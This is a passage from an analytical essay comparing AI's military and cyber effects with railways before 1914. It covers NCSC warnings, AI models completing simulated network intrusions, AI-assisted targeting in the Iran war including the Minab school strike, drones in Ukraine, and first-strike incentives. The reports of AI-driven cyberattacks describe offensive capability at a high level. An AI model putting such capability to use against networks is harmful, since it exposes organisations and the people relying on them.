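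Similarly, experts had not yet seen exploitation of software flaws in general rise in line with discovery as of 3 November, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But exploitation often takes time to detect, so a rise could already have begun.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's advisory agency on computer security, has made the most prominent case for the defender. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, published the article *Retaining Defensive Advantage in the Age of Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* in April 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize the agency's view as being that AI can eventually do more good than harm to security, provided that defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers. The NCSC has also proposed a system called Cyber Shield, in which some AI agents would look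 for weaknesses and others would defend against attacks as they happened. But Horne warned that AI would first expose organizations that had neglected basic precautions.

There is some evidence that AI helps defenders. In November Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. But this also means that everyone who runs Linux has more patches to install.

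Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency found the weaknesses they exploited were not new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is consistent with Horne's article, which had predicted early trouble for careless organizations. It also shows that attackers had found a use for AI before many defenders had closed well-known gaps.

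The NCSC drew some of its earlier optimism from tests in which AI did poorly. In March it reported that the best public models could complete a little over half of a simulated attack on a company network, and that their activity was noisy and fairly easy to detect. By July the strongest closed models finished a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network in six or seven attempts out of ten. The open-weight model Kimi K3, which anyone with enough computing power can run, did so in one attempt out of ten.

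In early December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that two AI models had solved its hardest hacking test, a simulated network called Zero Energy. The designers had not planted any flaws in the network, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The result suggests that the best models can get into a network even when nobody has deliberately left them a way in. It is weaker evidence about real organizations, where staff may notice an intruder and respond. The NCSC reacted on 1 December with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies, the agency told organizations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Only about a third of UK businesses had aimed to install them within two weeks.

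### How far the four conditions hold

A technology that speeds up preparation helps defenders if they control the infrastructure it needs, detect the attack in time, keep that infrastructure working, and face an attacker who slows down while advancing.

Defenders control their own code and computers but not the AI, so they meet the first condition only in part. Attackers can use the same models or similar ones, and most defenders have to rent theirs. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. The company could not separate its users by nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everybody, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. Foreign access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Defenders who rent AI from abroad can therefore lose it through a foreign government's decision,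 a risk French generals did not face with their railways in 1914.

Detecting a coming attack is harder for a computer defender than it was for a general staff in 1914. As Gavin's comparison suggests, an attacker who is studying a program gives no sign of it, so the defender often gets no warning before the break-in. AI can help once the attacker is in. Companies that monitor networks for customers say it has cut the time they need to investigate an incident from hours to minutes. Equifax took more than two months to notice its intruders. Faster investigation would have helped it a great deal, but only if it had been monitoring the right system.

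The third condition mostly holds for developers. An attacker cannot stop Mozilla from searching Firefox for flaws by attacking one of Mozilla's customers, and developers can keep copies of their code in many places. The small group of people who must approve the repairs is more vulnerable. Thousands of organizations may depend on the same open-source component, much as the British armies of 1918 depended on the rail yards at Amiens, and a flood of reports can delay its maintainers even without an attack.

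The last condition is the weakest. Kluck's soldiers had to walk beyond the railhead, but an AI agent that has broken into a network can keep working at full speed and run many attempts at once. By July, the best models were already completing the 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Defenders can obstruct an attacker by dividing a network into separate parts and limiting what each account can do. The NCSC's advice to connect fewer systems to the internet helps in a similar way, because it gives an attacker more to get through while the defender installs patches.

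## AI in military planning and targeting

AI mainly speeds up military staff work, such as finding targets, choosing weapons and scheduling strikes. Troops, ships and missiles move no faster than before, so an army that uses AI cannot keep attacking at full speed the way an AI agent can after breaking into a network. Railways also sped up preparation, but the French network stayed in France and mostly served whoever held it. Software works wherever its users have a connection, so an attacker can keep using it as he advances.

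But railways are an imperfect guide to AI. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) quote the defense analyst Paul Scharre's warning that "AI is not a discrete technology, like railroads or airplanes". They want debates to focus on particular systems, because a program that recommends bombing targets has different weaknesses from one that steers a drone. Programs that recommend targets played a large part in the war on Iran, and programs that steer drones are spreading in Ukraine.

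### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting program built by Palantir, to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). An officer can plan a strike in Maven by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

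Accounts differ on how much of the target selection AI did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude did not create targets directly but helped to identify points of interest. Both accounts may describe the same work, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer approves it.

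Much of the preparation predated the war. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, American officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks. The pace of the strikes also suggests the forces started with a long list. The Pentagon counted more than 2,000 targets in the first four days. If American forces hit about 1,000 of them on the first day, the daily rate then fell by about two-thirds.

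Finding targets faster does not shorten the rest of the work. *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (Modern War Institute, 2026) estimates that Gospel, a program Israel used in Gaza, recommends targets at least 50 times as fast as human analysts. If a staff needs five hours to find a target and five to check it, finding it 50 times as fast cuts the total from 10 hours to 5.1. To get the total down to minutes, the staff must also check faster, check in advance or check less.

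Checking the targets need not have delayed the campaign. If analysts had spent half an hour comparing old and new photographs of each of 1,000 targets, the work would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. An attacker who chooses when the war starts can also check the targets beforehand.

### The school at Minab

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016, according to Air Force Times, and the school had its own website. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the people choosing targets in 2026 never saw the note. The Los Angeles Times, as summarized by The Decoder, blames the strike partly on the missed note and partly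 on computer systems that did not exchange information.

More recently, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, the Pentagon's own target-development software repeatedly alerted officials to re-verify old intelligence, but they ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays the account).

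The number of dead is disputed. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157, while Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent, reported 168 children and 14 adults. American press reports usually put the number of children at a little over 120.

The mission also concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*. American officials who spoke to reporters called the strike a mistake based on old intelligence. These accounts are partly compatible, because officers could have aimed at the building believing that it was still part of the base. The laws of war require attackers to check what they are targeting, so such a mistake would not necessarily excuse them.

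The role of AI is harder to establish, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. According to Erfan's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a strongly partisan newsletter, Bloomberg's sources in the inquiry listed over-reliance on AI alongside old satellite images and staff cuts.

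An officer can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on an AI system's recommendation, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Wood and colleagues list it among the common objections to AI that advises commanders.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is a sensible use of AI because software can compare thousands of old and new photographs and pick out a wall that appeared ten years ago, though somebody still has to act on what it finds.

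American planners could approve targets faster than they updated the files on them. The problem seems loosely similar to the one Prussia had in 1866, when bread rotted at the frontier, in that speeding up one step moved the delay, or the risk, to the next.

### What AI could not speed up in Iran

The historian Niall Ferguson thinks that news reports "almost certainly exaggerate" AI's importance in the Iran campaign. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he points out that AI helped American forces hit many targets quickly, and therefore use up their missiles quickly. Some types will take many months to replace. Meanwhile, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly with threats, a few drone strikes and some mines. Ferguson writes that in early June the US government was tacitly admitting that it could not reopen the strait by force without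 unacceptable losses.

The attacker's stock of missiles limited the attack, much as the railhead did in 1914. Better planning let him use his missiles sooner but did not give him more of them. The analogy is incomplete because an attacker short of missiles can stop and wait, while Kluck's army could not wait safely in front of Paris.

The campaign also suggests that AI targeting works best against fixed targets such as bases and headquarters, which remain on a list for years, and less well against targets like a small boat laying mines, which may have moved within the hour. It is therefore a greater threat to defenders who depend on fixed infrastructure, as France did on its railways, than to those who can scatter their forces. But a bombing campaign is little evidence of how AI would affect an invading army, which has to gather troops in one place and then supply them as they advance.

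### Drones and massed troops in Ukraine

In Ukraine both armies have had to attack under constant observation. Small drones with cameras fly over the front day and night, and software helps interpret what they and other sensors record. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which Ukraine has used, combines data from satellites, radar, sound detectors and social media posts. Its models detect vehicles and changes in the ground, and it can alert officers when something they have specified appears. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often repeat the company's marketing about such products without checking it.

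An attacker has trouble hiding his preparations. If he gathers 50 armored vehicles behind his front, the defender may see them before they set off and strike them with artillery and drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research group, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60–80% of Ukraine's explosive first-person-view drones, each of which a pilot steers by watching video from its camera, failed to reach their targets, which Ukraine made up for by launching large numbers of them.

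During 2025 the Russians often sent only a few men forward at a time, on foot or on motorcycles, to slip between Ukrainian positions. Such groups are harder to spot and can take a village over several weeks. But they are too weak to exploit a gap quickly, so the defender usually has time to respond.

Most of these effects come from cheap cameras and human pilots rather than AI. AI matters more in the last part of a drone's flight, when software can keep the drone on its target if jamming cuts the pilot's link. In July 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits, one of several signs that this use was growing. Both armies also use AI to help shoot drones down. Adam Ropelewski, writing in the Modern War Institute's journal, found no evidence that any country had used an AI weapon without a human taking part in the decision.

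Surveillance does not rule out surprise. In August 2024 Ukrainian brigades crossed into Russia's Kursk region and advanced quickly despite Russia's many drones, partly because few Russian troops guarded that stretch of border. A warning is also useless if commanders ignore it, as the Russians did at Gorlice. AI could help analysts notice a column sooner after a drone films it, but the general still has to believe the report and have troops to send.

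The same drones threaten the defender. In early 2025 Russian drones attacked the road from Sumy to Sudzha that supplied Ukrainian troops in Kursk. Some were controlled through a fiber-optic cable instead of by radio, so the Ukrainians could not jam them. The attacks made it very hard to bring in supplies or evacuate the wounded, and Ukraine lost Sudzha in March. Elsewhere Ukrainian troops hung nets over supply roads and used ground robots and large drones to deliver food and ammunition.

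A rough calculation shows why supply is so vulnerable. Suppose a vehicle has a 1% chance of being hit for every kilometer it drives within range of enemy drones, and that this zone begins 15 km behind the front. The vehicle has an 86% chance of surviving a one-way trip to the front, but a supply truck also has to return, which lowers its chance to 0.99³⁰, or 74%. After four round trips, only 30% of the trucks would be left. If an attacker had advanced 10 km beyond his old front, the round trip would be 50 km and a truck's chance of surviving each one would fall to 61%.

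Drones also affect whether a defender's reserves arrive before an attacker breaks through. In the earlier example from the trench war, a reserve division arrived in 39 hours, the last five of them on the march, while an attacker moving at 6 km a day needed 40 hours to cross 10 km of defenses. If drones cut the attacker's pace to 3 km a day, he would need 80 hours. But drones might also force the reserves to cover the last stretch in small groups at night. If that took 36 hours instead of five, the division would arrive after 70 hours, still in time, but if it took 48, the division would arrive after 82 hours, too late.

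So railways support only a limited inference. Drones have probably helped the defender in Ukraine so far, because they slow the attacker, who has to expose more men for longer. But in 1914 a reserve division was fairly safe until it reached the trenches, and this is no longer true. If longer-range drones or better software for finding hidden vehicles let an attacker cut off the defender's reserves before advancing, the attacker could gain the advantage.

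### Slow adoption and the lesson of electricity

Building the industry and skills that an army draws on takes a country longer than any other preparation for war. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that AI will change military power slowly because it is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and depends on other inventions to be useful. The paper treats the steam engine as such a technology and railways as one of its uses, though its main case is electricity.

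They find that electricity helped armies and navies directly through many separate uses, including searchlights, radio and the firing of ships' guns, and indirectly by raising factory output. Adoption was slow. Practical generators appeared in the 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of Britain's battle fleet could aim and fire its guns from one central position. The US Navy needed about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because captains did not want to take orders from shore. Radar, perhaps the most important military use, matured only in the Second World War.

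Most forecasters also misjudged which military uses of electricity would matter. Many expected electric death rays, and even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who promoted electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. Ding and Dafoe expect people to make a similar mistake about AI by concentrating on autonomous weapons and overlooking logistics, intelligence and manufacturing.

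Ding and Dafoe's second claim is that such technologies favor armies backed by strong civilian industry. In 1904 Russia jammed Japanese naval radio, one of the first uses of electronic warfare. Yet in 1914 its army had so little equipment and training that the Germans could read its marching orders before Tannenberg. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, a narrower technology, and they take this as evidence that general backwardness was not the whole explanation.

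The comparison is suggestive but weak. It covers only one technology and two countries, and Russia's submarines were hardly independent of the electrical industry, since they depended on German engines. But railways fit the argument about delay fairly well, since they first carried soldiers in 1830 and France was still wasting much of its network's capacity in 1870.

Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows the same schedule as electricity, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. They allow that adoption may be getting faster, and events since 2021 support that. Maven alone had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, but having many users does not mean that an army has reorganized to use the software well. The files on Minab were stored in systems that did not exchange information, and similar unfinished work delayed the benefits of electricity.

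### Could a short lead be decisive?

Others think a small lead in AI could settle a contest between great powers. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites two widely read essays that make this case, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. On this view, a country with slightly better AI could use it to speed up its research, including AI research, and pull further ahead before its rival could respond. In May 2026, Anthropic made the more modest claim that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous" to the United States.

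The disagreement is about whether a lead would last long enough for an armed force to use it. If a force takes 15 years to absorb a new technology, as the US Navy did with radio, a two-year lead will end long before the force can benefit from it. If AI made the process ten times as fast, it would take 18 months and could be finished before the lead ended.

Prussia's experience in 1866 suggests both views may be partly right, though this too is an inference. Prussia concentrated its army about three weeks faster than Austria, which helped it win, but that speed depended on its staff's earlier planning. Similarly, a short lead in AI may be decisive only for a country that has already done the slow work of adopting it.

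Pruet and colleagues leave the question open. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told them in an interview that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. They also describe how a small lead in planning could suddenly give one side options it did not have before. If one side's AI can plan ten moves ahead and the other's only eight, the first side can set traps whose danger appears on the ninth move, beyond what the other can foresee.

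A general staff of 1914 would have recognized the proposed measure of compute mobilization latency, the time between a government's decision to use the country's computers for a national purpose and the moment they are ready. A second measure, national inference compute, is how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce, similar to the trains per day that planners once counted. Rivals would find these figures harder to estimate than railway capacity, because an advance made inside a small data center may be invisible from outside.

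### Attack, defense and the temptation to strike first

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, part of a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, Horowitz (2026) considers whether AI could help a country destroy its enemy's nuclear missiles before they are launched. Drones and image recognition might track the trucks that carry the missiles. But he points out that to destroy a truck, the country would also have to send the truck's location to a weapon, and the weapon would have to reach the truck.

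Suppose a truck drives at 40 km/h, a staff needs 30 minutes to order a strike and the missile flies for 15. When the missile arrives, the truck could be anywhere within 30 km of where it was spotted, an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. If AI cuts the staff's work to one minute, the radius shrinks to under 11 km and the area to about 360 square kilometers, which is still far too large for one conventional missile to cover. Hitting the truck would require tracking it continuously during the flight, and Horowitz doubts that a country could rely on doing so for every truck at once.

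He also sees benefits for the defender. Software that recognizes a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to decide whether the alarm is real. But leaders who expect to lose a conventional war very quickly might let local commanders fire nuclear weapons, or plan to launch on the first warning. He expects the worst mistakes early on, while people trust AI more than it deserves. He thinks having the best technology matters less than working out how to use it, and that those who do so usually win.

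Pruet and colleagues link the prospect of a decisive lead to the risk of war. If AI improves military power gradually, a weaker country has little reason to attack, since it would suffer more from the war than from waiting. But if AI brings sudden dominance, attacking may look less harmful than waiting. For example, suppose an attack would do the weaker country 30 units of harm and has a 50% chance of stopping a rival whose dominance would do it 100. If the country thinks dominance is 10% likely, attacking prevents only 5 units of harm on average. At 80%, it prevents 40, which is more than the 30 it causes.

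Ferguson applies this reasoning to Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He argues that new AI favors aggressors in the short run, though he bases this mainly on cyberattacks and accepts that the advantage may later return to the defense. He thinks China's leaders could conclude that waiting makes them more exposed to an American attack. They might then try to take control of Taiwan's trade without invading, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties there.

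He offers little direct evidence that Chinese leaders are planning this, and much of his case rests on his reading of Xi Jinping's psychology. But the mechanism has a precedent in German fears about the growth of Russia's railways before 1914. A government that expects its rival's AI to become decisive could reason the same way, even if the rival's army would need decades to use it.
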